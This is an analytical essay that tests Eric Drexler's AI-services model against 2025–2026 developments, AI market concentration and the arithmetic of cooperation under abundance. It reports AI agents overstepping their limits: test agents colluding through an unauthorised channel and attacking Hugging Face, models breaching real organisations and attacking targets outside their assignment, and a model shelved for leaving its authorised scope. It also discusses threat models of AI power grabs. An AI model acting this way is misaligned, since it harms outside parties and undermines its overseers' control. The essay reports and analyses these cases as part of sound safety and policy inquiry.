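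Barnett's readers disagreed about whether these models had become services or agents. One argued that copies of ChatGPT have the same memories, updates and nearly the same values, so if they ever tried to take power they would act much more like one agent than like the varied economy of services in Drexler's report. Barnett replied that GPT-4 made no long-term plans with its copies and was "just a bounded service". The reader thought this was mostly a business decision that would soon change, and suggested making a bet and revisiting the question in two years. Another reader pointed out that separate sessions can be useful for safety, because a fresh session of GPT-4 could recognise rule-breaking in a text that another session had been tricked into writing. A checker from a different developer would be better still.

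In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler claimed that AI had developed as he predicted. He wrote that systems with many components had become dominant, and that so-called agentic products organised work on particular tasks rather than pursuing goals of their own. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he adds that large technology companies already run systems in which one model directs specialised agents, and that this has halved computing costs in some cases. For the general trend he cites a February 2024 article by AI researchers at Berkeley, which is old by the standards of the field. His claim is also about how engineers arrange AI systems. A group of specialised models can be as hard to control as a single one, as a large group of agents showed in July 2026.

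### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Much of everyday AI still looks the way Drexler said it would. Developers train a model, release a fixed version and run many copies of it, and people give each copy a task with an end. Even automated AI research still somewhat fits this pattern. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported the same month that people had needed to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

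This is close to Drexler's account of how research would speed up, but it is OpenAI's description of itself at one moment. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it is hard to tell from the intern how much direction people will give that researcher.

The tasks have meanwhile grown much longer. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, judged by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent figures by up to a fifth. By May it had measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it warned that its tests were unreliable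 beyond that point.

A 16-hour task is still bounded, but longer tasks weaken the argument that a system with a limited job has no use for extra resources. Suppose a system could halve the work on its task by first spending an hour's worth of effort on gaining access to something outside its assignment. On a task of three and a half minutes, that effort would far exceed the saving. On a task of 214 minutes, it would save 47 minutes overall, and on a 16-hour task, seven hours. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that a system can have a reason to overstep without an unlimited future, if its task is long enough and there is too little to stop it.

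In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and published its findings in August. The roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

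The incident counts against both sides of the 2023 argument. The agents attacked a real company while carrying out a bounded task. Isolation, which Drexler's safeguard against collusion needs, had failed on a large scale. But the motive METR found was far from world domination, and some 500 agents did not take part, which fits poorly with the idea that a system's copies will act as one. Drexler could also reply that a crowd of agents taking the same test is nothing like an architecture with critics and monitors in opposing roles. That is fair, but his critics and monitors would also need reliable isolation.

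Anthropic's models have also overstepped. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that they had breached three real organisations during safety tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September, according to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. With OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, a pre-release version attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One simulation without the usual filters can't establish a trend, but in this case the more capable model was worse at staying within its task.

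Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Possible, competitive, chosen

Ordinary use is good evidence that moderately capable AI systems can work as bounded services. The incidents of 2026 make this much less certain for the most capable systems. A service has to stay within its limits, and in these incidents the systems did not stay within the limits people had set. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, takes the pessimistic view that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, whatever their makers would prefer. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that view but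 doesn't prove it, because engineers may yet find better ways to enforce the limits, and Drexler's full arrangement of separate planners, critics and monitors has not had a public test with systems this capable.

The evidence on competition is mixed. Integrated models have taken over work that used to need several components, as Shah predicted, and people now delegate longer stretches of work without stepping in. Both developments favour systems with more freedom. But overstepping has proved expensive, because a company can't sell a model it can't trust to stay within its scope. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to want reliable bounds, much as Drexler expected. This pressure works best on failures that somebody notices before release. None of this evidence covers the harder case of an owner or an army that gains by letting a system operate without such bounds.

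The claim about developers' choices has the least support. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Most of these systems are still agents only in Drexler's weaker sense, since someone gives them a job and the job ends. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a system that exceeds its bounds, but OpenAI had already built it.

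## Would AI services be held by many or by few?

Even if developers kept every AI system to a bounded task, one company could own them all. Drexler accepted this in section 34 of his 2019 report, which describes automated AI research as "compatible with both strong and weak centralization". Many independent laboratories could each automate their own work. But he expected automation to favour organisations with private tools, integrated systems and large resources, and he granted that fast enough progress could leave one of them far ahead.

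AI research would look much the same whether many or few owned the services. A single owner would still divide it into tasks such as writing benchmarks and designing networks, because how engineers organise work has little to do with who owns the results. The services model therefore removes one reason to expect concentrated power, the idea that advanced AI must come as one machine, but leaves the ordinary economic reasons in place.

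Drexler thought centralisation could have advantages. Policymakers might prefer to have strong capabilities in few hands, where they would be easier to control. Or they might divide complementary capabilities between organisations, so that each would depend on the others and could see what they were doing.

### The advantage of size

Much of the cost of an AI model comes before the first sale. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe a large fixed cost for training a general model, a smaller one for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for answering each request. If training costs F, answering a request costs c, and a company serves q requests, its average cost per request is F/q + c, ignoring adaptation.

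Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $1 billion and each job costs $1 to run. A company that sells a billion jobs has an average cost of $2 per job, while a rival that sells 100 million has an average cost of $11. Even if its model is just as good, the rival loses money at any price below $11, while the larger company can charge $5 and make a $3 billion profit.

As in Barnett's example, the owner of a general model can also spread the training cost over many kinds of work. A company that only translates would have to recover the whole cost from translation, so it will usually do better to rent a general model and adapt it. That makes it both a customer and a competitor of the larger company.

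How many providers this leaves depends on how fast the market grows compared with training costs. If customers pay $12 billion a year more than the running costs, and each provider has to spend $1 billion a year on training, the market can support at most 12 providers. If training rises to $4 billion, it can support three. If the market also grows fourfold, it can support 12 again. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that such spending on leading models was roughly tripling every year. At that rate, the computing to train a leading model in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion. They thought it unclear whether costs or expected revenues would rise faster.

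### How a lead could grow

In section 16 of the report, Drexler uses self-driving cars to illustrate a further advantage of size. Human drivers learn separately, but the maker of self-driving cars collects experience from the whole fleet, trains new software centrally and sends it to every car. A fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. If every car drives 10,000 miles a year, a company with 100,000 cars collects a billion miles of experience in one year, while a company with 1,000 cars would need 100 years.

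Drexler argued that advanced AI agents would learn from pooled experience, rather than each from its own life as people imagine. Software is easy to copy, so everyone could in principle have the skills a system has learned, but the company that pooled the experience decides who may download them.

A lead in data need not last. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that companies that are behind can benefit more from new data if the value of extra data falls quickly enough as a company collects more. Suppose a system's error rate halves whenever its data quadruples. A newcomer that goes from one million examples to four million might cut its errors from 8 per cent to 4, while the leader would have to go from 16 million to 64 million to get from 2 per cent to 1. Korinek and Vipra also doubt that user data is the main source of improvement in language models. ChatGPT users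 also gain little when others join, unlike users of a social network.

Catching up is harder in chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that in February 2024 Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, on which developers train most AI models. Several other companies had near-monopolies in their own parts of chip production. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich democracies, warns in its briefing *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) that control of power generation and grid connections could also become a source of market power. It expects large companies with their own data centres to cope better than small rivals with energy shocks and interrupted supplies.

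The most serious possibility is that AI will speed up AI research, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with better models for its own use makes faster progress on the next ones and may pull further ahead. They add that this can happen only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly.

A simple model (not theirs) shows how much depends on the condition. Let a laboratory's capability x grow at a rate of k·xᵖ, where p measures how strongly better AI speeds up research after allowing for each advance being harder than the last. Suppose one laboratory starts at 110 and another at 100.

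- If p = 1, both grow by the same percentage, and the first stays exactly 10 per cent ahead.
- If p is less than 1, the percentage lead shrinks. With p = 0 and a gain of 10 a month, the laboratories reach 210 and 200 after ten months, and the lead has halved.
- If p = 2, and the second laboratory starts by growing at a rate of 10 per cent a month, it reaches 1,000 after nine months. The first reaches 11,000.

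The last case can't continue for long, because the formula soon gives infinite capability. But it shows that a small lead could become decisive even if neither side changes its strategy. Nobody has measured p well enough to say which case applies. The model also leaves out what laboratories learn from one another. They used to publish most of their methods, but Korinek and Vipra report that competition after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made them much more secretive.

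### Hanson's question about lumps

Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) compares worries about giant AI systems with an old worry about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected one monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few companies that ran everything. Hanson, an economist, says most scholars no longer expect unregulated companies to grow so large, and he thinks people who write about AI risk have ignored the reasons.

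Hanson separates two ways in which progress could be lumpy. Innovation is lumpy if a few huge discoveries matter more than thousands of small ones, so the team that makes one can leap ahead of everybody else. He had long argued that innovation is rarely like this. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do many of them together to do them well. Drexler's model assumes they are not, but critics such as Shah and Ngo thought they would be.

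Economists have studied a similar question about companies for decades, called "make or buy". An airline could bake its own bread rolls, but a bakery can do that more cheaply, and the contract is easy to write. The airline is more likely to plan its own routes, because route planning affects its other decisions and a contract could hardly cover everything that might change. Companies grow when work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, Hanson says, smaller companies tend to be more efficient.

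He concludes that anyone who fears huge AI providers should first look at the policies that already favour large technology companies. His examples include the fixed cost of complying with regulation, taxes and rules that apply to dealings between companies but not within them, incentives to pool patents, and the lack of "common carrier" rules, which would oblige a network to serve all customers on equal terms.

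The comparison is useful, but Hanson made it before general language models changed the costs. Unlike a bakery, a company developing a general model has to spend billions of dollars before its first sale, and its models can help it develop better ones. His argument is strongest for the thousands of services that companies build on top of a general model, and weaker for the model itself.

### Competition from 2023 to 2026

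*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's study, found that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of its competitors. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described competition as fierce.

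They judged the gaps between models using a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. Each model gets a score like a chess rating, and if one model's score is Δ points above another's, the chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). In November 2024 OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so people would prefer it only about 55 per cent of the time. They would prefer it to the original GPT-4, which was 154 points behind it, 71 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

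The market has since become more crowded. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of available models rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period. Customers don't always save that much, because an AI agent generates far more text per task than a chatbot does.

The OECD also tracks which developers offer the best performance at some price. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually keeps its place for only a few months. This is good evidence that, as Hanson expected, innovation has not been very lumpy. It is weaker evidence of who has the most powerful AI, because a developer can earn a place on the list with a cheap model of modest ability.

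Spending is much more concentrated. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. By another count, which Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 after the first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned to spend $725 billion. Not all of that money goes into AI, but few other companies could raise such sums. Three companies had 74 per cent of the world market for cloud computing in 2023.

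The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. Such models have put some pressure on the leaders but remain behind them. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 58 points in late September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. The highest closed score had been 53 earlier in the month, so a single release can change the gap by several points.

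For some abilities, the gap is deliberate. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a "critical" level of hacking ability, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get full access to that ability. There are obvious safety reasons for this, but it also means that a developer chooses who may use the strongest tools. The OECD had warned in June that selective access to the most capable models can favour large, established companies in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance.

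The prediction of natural monopoly has so far failed, though the reasoning behind it may still be right. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who said that the leading laboratories' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running their models, which left little to pay for training. Online platforms went through a similar stage in the early 2000s, when many companies competed at a loss for years until most gave up and the survivors became dominant. The large number of AI developers in 2026 could be a lasting feature of the market, or it could depend on investors' willingness to keep funding them.

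### Access and control

Falling prices show that many people can use advanced AI, but not that many people control it. Cursor has sold an AI tool for programmers that relies partly on other companies' models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX develops the Grok models, so OpenAI would otherwise have been supplying a competitor.

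Cursor had about eleven weeks' notice and could turn to other suppliers. For a customer like Cursor, losing one supplier is a nuisance if eight companies offer similar models, but if one company is far ahead, its customers may have to accept whatever terms it sets. A country whose hospitals, banks and army all rent AI from abroad also risks a foreign government ordering every supplier under its authority to stop at once. The OECD mentions export controls among the risks for countries that depend on imported AI.

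How secure a user is depends on what others can still withhold.

| How the user holds AI | What others can still withhold |
|---|---|
| Buys a service from a provider | The service itself |
| Runs an open-weight model on rented computers | The computers, and later versions of the model |
| Runs an open-weight model on its own computers | Later versions, and replacement chips |
| Trains its own models on its own computers | New chips, unless it can make them |

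Even the last kind of user is rarely independent, since no country can easily make the most advanced chips alone. This dependence can be useful, because when different companies dominate chip design, manufacturing equipment and production, none can do without the others, and each can obstruct a customer that tries to dominate the rest of the world. This arrangement resembles the division of complementary capabilities that Drexler mentions as a policy option, although it arose for commercial reasons. But obstruction works slowly, because a customer with a large stock of chips can keep using them for years.

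### A few providers in two countries

The OECD reports that developers in the United States and China make the overwhelming majority of leading models. If that continues, the world might end up with perhaps half a dozen providers in two countries selling cheap and excellent services to everyone else. Whether that would be distributed depends on how many independent powers those providers represent.

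The number of companies providing AI services is a poor guide to how many separate powers control those services. Four American providers compete for customers, but they all answer to one government, which may be able to direct them in an emergency. Having four providers is still much better than having one for an American worried about a domestic monopoly, but Brazil or Indonesia may in effect be dealing with a single power.

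Two powers of similar strength could still prevent each other from taking sole control, which is the minimum Drexler's argument needs. Their rivalry could also help other countries, because a country that lost one supplier could turn to the other. If the two powers cooperated closely, other countries would lose that choice.

Other countries could still become much richer. The OECD expects countries without strong AI industries to gain from higher productivity, though they would receive only a small share of the profits from developing AI. That might satisfy Drexler's requirement that almost everyone be much better off. But others could change the terms on which these countries kept their gains. Control of AI services would be distributed between the two leading powers, and the remaining countries would depend on them.

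### Measures that could spread control

Some policies make it easier for customers to switch providers. If all providers accepted requests in the same format, a hospital could replace one model with another in an afternoon. Korinek and Vipra suggest such common standards, and rules requiring providers to treat similar customers alike. They compare AI models to public utilities such as electricity. A rule against refusing service might have protected a company in Cursor's position, but one country's regulator has little power to protect customers in another. Easier switching also would not reduce the cost of training a rival model.

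Antitrust law can stop a leader from buying its competitors or favouring its own products, but regulators also have to watch for deals that are not formally mergers. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid $650 million for a licence, without buying the company. To weaken the intelligence feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra propose that governments require leading laboratories to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. This would address the most dangerous source of a widening lead, but it is the measure a government is least likely to adopt if it fears a foreign rival, because the shared results would be hard to keep from that rival.

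Open weights spread control more than any other measure, because a developer can't take back a model that others have already downloaded. But the developer can't take it back from criminals either, or repair a fault in every copy. Some licences also let the developer keep some control. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Vipra and Korinek pointed out in a 2023 study that concentration can have safety benefits, since a company without close competitors is under less pressure to release a model early. Spreading control more widely could therefore make accidents and misuse more likely, especially with systems as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

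Governments can also pay for computing power, so that universities and smaller countries can train or at least run their own models. The American government has a programme to give university researchers access to AI resources, and several governments subsidise chip factories. The sums are small compared with private spending. Korinek and Vipra put the American chip subsidies of 2022 at just over $50 billion and the European Union's programme of 2023 at €43 billion, both spread over several years. Public money on this scale could ensure that many countries can run good open models, but not that they can compete with the leaders in training new ones. They would still rely on others to publish new models.

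## Why would abundance favour cooperation?

Two powers with advanced AI may be able to stop each other from taking sole control, but that doesn't give either of them a reason not to try. Drexler's third premise is that abundance does, because it makes an assured share better than a gamble on sole control. He sketched the argument in his 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 essay with the same title.

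### Half of a much larger total

In the essay, Drexler imagines two rivals, A and B, who each hold half of a fixed quantity of resources, set at 1. Whatever A gains, B loses, so their interests are opposed. Drexler then lets the total grow, first by 50 per cent and then a thousandfold, and compares taking half of it with taking 90 per cent.

In this comparison, Drexler assumes that extra resources matter less to those who already have more, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. He uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling has the same value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A power that ends up with m times its starting resources gains ln m (the natural logarithm of m) in utility.

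If the total grows by 50 per cent, half of it is 0.75, which is 1.5 times what A started with and a gain of ln 1.5 = 0.41. Taking 90 per cent would give A 1.35, which is 2.7 times its starting level and a gain of ln 2.7 = 0.99. The gain from the larger share is 2.45 times the gain from half, so A would be strongly tempted to take it.

If the total grows a thousandfold, A gains ln 1,000 = 6.91 by taking half of it and ln 1,800 = 7.50 by taking 90 per cent. The gain from the larger share is now only 1.09 times as large. Nearly all of A's gain comes from the growth rather than from beating B.

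The amount of growth also matters to B. If a rival takes 90 per cent of the total after 50 per cent growth, B is left with 0.15, less than a third of what B has now. After thousandfold growth, the same split would leave B with 100, two hundred times what B has now.

### What odds would justify a grab?

Suppose A can either take half for certain or try to seize 90 per cent, succeeding with probability p. If the attempt fails, A stays at its starting level, so its gain is zero. When the total grows by a factor of G, the sure half is worth ln G and the gamble is worth p × ln(1.8G), so A does better by gambling only if p is greater than ln G / ln(1.8G). This break-even probability is 41 per cent if the total grows by 50 per cent, and 92 per cent if it grows a thousandfold.

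The result depends heavily on what the loser keeps. If the loser instead keeps 10 per cent of the enlarged total, growth multiplies every outcome equally and cancels out of the comparison. The break-even chance of winning then solves p × ln 1.8 + (1 − p) × ln 0.2 = 0, which gives 73 per cent at any level of growth.

| Growth of the total | Logarithmic utility, loser stays at starting level | Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 10% of the new total | Linear utility, loser stays at starting level |
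|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 73% | 29% |
| 10-fold | 80% | 73% | 53% |
| 100-fold | 89% | 73% | 55% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% | 73% | 56% |

Growth therefore discourages a grab only if the loser misses the gains or suffers something worse. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict. If A regards destruction as equivalent to losing all but a thousandth of its present resources, its break-even chance of winning is already 93 per cent with 50 per cent growth, and only 96 per cent with thousandfold growth. In that case, A is deterred mostly by fear of destruction. A milder defeat becomes easier to bear as the world grows richer, because a loser who keeps a tenth of the total is better off than today once the total has grown more than fivefold.

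The 92 per cent figure also assumes that A is certain to receive its half. If A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B will cheat and leave A at its starting level, the break-even chance falls to 74 per cent. The break-even chance is also lower when there are more rivals. Among ten equal powers, a fair share is a tenth, so 90 per cent is nine times as much, and the break-even chance at thousandfold growth is 76 per cent. However, defeating nine rivals would usually be harder than defeating one.

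In the talk, Drexler added that "greed brings risk", because an attempt to take nearly everything creates a conflict that would not otherwise exist. But by his arithmetic, the victim also has less reason to resist. Suppose growth is thousandfold and A offers B just 10 per cent. B would gain ln 200 = 5.30 by accepting, compared with 6.91 from an equal share. If failed resistance would leave B at its starting level, B should fight for an equal share only if its chance of success is better than 77 per cent. The model therefore supports peace more strongly than it supports a fair division, since a stubborn power could exploit B's reluctance to fight.

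### The view from today

Logarithmic utility is awkward for the argument because it makes the extra share worth as much in a rich world as in a poor one. The difference in utility between getting 90 per cent and getting half is always ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the total is 1 or 1,000. The ratio falls from 2.45 to 1.09 only because the gain common to both choices has grown.

Drexler recognises this in a footnote and appeals to how the choice looks from today's position. Most people with $100,000 a year to spend would be far more eager to double it than to turn a windfall of $100 million into $200 million, although both steps are equal under logarithmic utility. He adds that leaders must in effect face a single decision about a very large expansion, because a series of small decisions would look different.

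The condition about a single decision matters if losing means missing the growth. Seventeen successive increases of 50 per cent multiply the total by nearly 1,000. A power that considers one increase at a time, and expects to lose only that increase if it fails, faces a threshold of 41 per cent each time. If it treats the whole expansion as a single gain that it could lose, the threshold is 92 per cent. But if it expects even the loser to keep a tenth, the threshold is 73 per cent whether it considers the increases separately or together.

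A different problem is that the windfall example suggests logarithmic utility is the wrong assumption. If people care less about a second $100 million than about a second $100,000, their utility levels off faster than a logarithm. One simple function with this property (not Drexler's) is 1 − 1/m, which approaches 1 as m grows. Taking 90 per cent rather than half then adds 0.30 to utility if the total grows by 50 per cent, but only 0.0004 if it grows a thousandfold. Almost any fixed loss from conflict, such as deaths, would outweigh such a small gain.

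This is a stronger version of Drexler's argument because it doesn't depend on ratios or on how badly the loser fares. He comes close to making it when he lists desires that people can fully satisfy as a further reason for cooperation. The argument works well for food, housing and medical care, but governments also have desires that are harder to satisfy.

### Wants that do not level off

Utility is linear for an actor that values each extra unit as much as the last. A movement might want to convert as many people or settle as many planets as possible, and a unified AI agent might want to make as much of something as it could. If failure leaves such an actor at its starting level, growth raises the break-even chance of success from 29 per cent to 53 per cent by the time the total has grown tenfold. Even a thousandfold increase raises it only to 56 per cent, and it can never go much higher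 because half of the total is always five-ninths of 90 per cent of it. If the loser keeps a tenth of the total, the threshold is 50 per cent.

An actor of this kind would therefore risk everybody's abundance for slightly better than even odds of winning. Actors who value only complete victory would accept even worse odds, because an equal share gives them nothing they want. How closely real leaders resemble either type is an empirical question outside the model. Drexler's conclusion thus depends on an assumption about motives that abundance won't make true.

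### Goods that growth does not multiply

AI could multiply manufactured goods without creating more land on Earth. Suppose a power gives equal weight to both, and a grab would capture 90 per cent of each. With logarithmic utility, thousandfold growth in goods alone counts as only about 32-fold growth overall (the square root of 1,000), and the 92 per cent threshold falls to 85 per cent. If manufactured goods have only a tenth of the weight, the same growth counts as a doubling, and the threshold falls to 54 per cent.

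For some goods, one party's gain is another's loss by definition. For example, only one country can be the most powerful in the world. Drexler suggests that abundance could end poverty while leaving everyone's rank unchanged, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people owning "only" orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their present rank, but it wouldn't resolve a conflict between two governments that both want to be first.

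Concern for status makes fighting more attractive. Suppose A cares about its wealth relative to B's as much as about its own wealth, so that its utility is ln m plus the logarithm of A's resources divided by B's. If the loser keeps a tenth, A's break-even chance of winning falls from 73 to 58 per cent, and growth doesn't affect it. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that status contests become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet their basic needs, so rich societies may be less peaceful than many people assume. The argument concerns competition within societies, but it suggests that states could keep fighting under abundance, though over different things.

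Power over other people is an even harder case. Drexler says the value some people place on it "remains problematic" and connects it with security. If A wants to command B and B wants to be free, making them both richer doesn't give both what they want. It may even make power more attractive, since a ruler can do more with a rich and productive population than with a poor one.

Sacred places raise a further difficulty because rivals may be unable to divide them. Suppose two states claim the same holy city, and each would give up a tenth of its wealth to hold it. If their utility is logarithmic in wealth, each would still give up a tenth if both were a thousand times richer. The payment needed to buy off either state would therefore grow in proportion to their wealth, and many believers would refuse any payment. The states could share the city, take turns or draw lots, but each would have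 to trust the other to keep to the arrangement.

In the talk, Drexler predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd. That is plausible for the oil and fish there, but no increase in production can give two governments sole sovereignty over the same reef. In the later essay, he concedes that competition for resources has left religious, ethnic and other grievances that would persist even if the competition disappeared. Information, by contrast, is easy to share. Two rivals can both benefit from a cure for a disease or a better battery design without either giving up its own copy.

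### Is a thousandfold increase possible?

Drexler uses the factor of 1,000, which he does not derive, to illustrate how far he expects AI to expand implementation capacity. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that AI will speed up every stage from design to deployment and that people will often get around apparent bottlenecks by replacing a whole process instead of improving its slowest part.

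Growth on this scale is well within physical limits. In the talk, Drexler described using 10²⁶ watts of solar power as realistic in the long run. Humanity now uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, so a thousandfold increase would take a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. But that is more than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so people would need to collect much of the energy in space or use energy far more efficiently.

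The most ambitious technology Drexler has in mind is atomically precise manufacturing. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* defines this as guiding the motion of reactive molecules to build progressively larger components and systems. Such factories could in principle turn cheap raw materials into almost any product, including more factories.

Drexler says that a committee of the US National Academies endorsed the physical principles as sound in 2006 and called for a research programme. The committee's chapter, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), is more cautious. The committee accepted that the technical arguments use established science, and that scientists had already placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. But it found the feasibility of large-scale manufacturing difficult to judge because many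 of the key ideas had not been demonstrated by experiment. It concluded that the perfection and complexity such products could eventually attain "cannot be predicted with confidence".

One of the committee's concerns was manufacturing errors. Suppose each placement of a part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, and mistakes are not corrected. A device with a million parts would come out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, but one with ten million parts would do so only once in about 22,000 attempts. The proposed machines would therefore need extremely low error rates or ways to correct mistakes, as well as very high speed and efficiency. The committee supported research to find out whether the technology would work, without endorsing the technology itself. It favoured funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that linked to the theory.

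The field was still discussing basic designs seventeen years later. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) collects proposals from a workshop, including a "molecular printer" that would place molecular blocks one by one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, name highly scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that very rapid AI progress might bring forward by years or decades. They also warn that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

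### What economists expect

Most economists expect far less than thousandfold growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts and skilled forecasters, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' central forecast was for the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI would outperform all software engineers and run companies as well as highly competent chief executives. Even in that scenario, they expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent.

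AI has advanced since the survey closed, but better AI alone may not change these forecasts much, because the economists had already considered a world with extremely capable AI. Their doubts were mostly about how quickly it would affect production. Power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build, and companies are slow to reorganise.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, offer a theory of why growth might stay slow. They treat the tasks in production as "weak links", meaning that plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. In a simple version where all tasks are equally important, total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs. If AI makes the output of 90 per cent of tasks unlimited and the other tasks stay as they are, total output rises only tenfold. If all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks and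 do them equally well, it rises a hundredfold. With the same movement of workers, AI would have to take over about 97 per cent of tasks for output to rise a thousandfold.

Jones and Tonetti calibrate a much richer model to American data since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the entire economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is a sign that the equations have left something out, but the result still shows how strongly growth depends on automating the last few tasks.

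Others reach runaway growth from different assumptions. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), more production yields more data, which allows more automation, which lets machines take over more of production. If there is also investment in machines, the model's output can become infinite in a finite time. Peter McCluskey, who earlier commented on Drexler's report, makes a more concrete forecast in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He reports that Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent annual growth by 2040, but he expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

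At a constant rate of growth g, multiplying output by G takes ln G / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to tenfold | Years to thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists' central forecast | 93 | 280 |
| 3.5% | Economists' forecast for rapid AI progress | 67 | 201 |
| 7% | Top of their 80% range for rapid progress | 34 | 102 |
| 13% | Jones's fastest scenario for 2040 | 19 | 57 |
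| 30% | McCluskey's minimum for 2040 | 9 | 26 |

Only the last two rates would bring a thousandfold increase within a human lifetime. But these are forecasts of GDP, which can understate physical abundance. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse distinguish the two in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they argue that robots could remove the human bottleneck in building factories and infrastructure. If the quantity of manufactured goods grew a thousandfold, but their prices fell so far that they remained a tenth of all spending, real GDP would only about double, by the same arithmetic as for land. Drexler's model requires growth in whatever leaders value, which neither GDP nor the number of machines measures exactly.

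The argument doesn't strictly need a thousandfold increase. If losing means missing the growth, a tenfold increase raises the break-even chance to 80 per cent, and a further hundredfold increase adds only 12 percentage points. At 30 per cent annual growth, a tenfold increase would take nine years, soon enough to matter to people now in government.

But leaders will respond to the growth they expect, not the growth that physics allows. A leader who accepts the economists' central forecast expects 50 per cent growth over about sixteen years, and so faces a threshold close to 41 per cent. Drexler said in the talk that the technologies people find credible and those that are realistic do not overlap at all, so he recommended starting with plausible possibilities such as very cheap solar power and extensive automation. This makes the subject easier to discuss but weakens the incentive to cooperate,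 because a leader who expects only a threefold increase would still gamble with a 65 per cent chance of success.

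## Would national leaders take a safe share or gamble?

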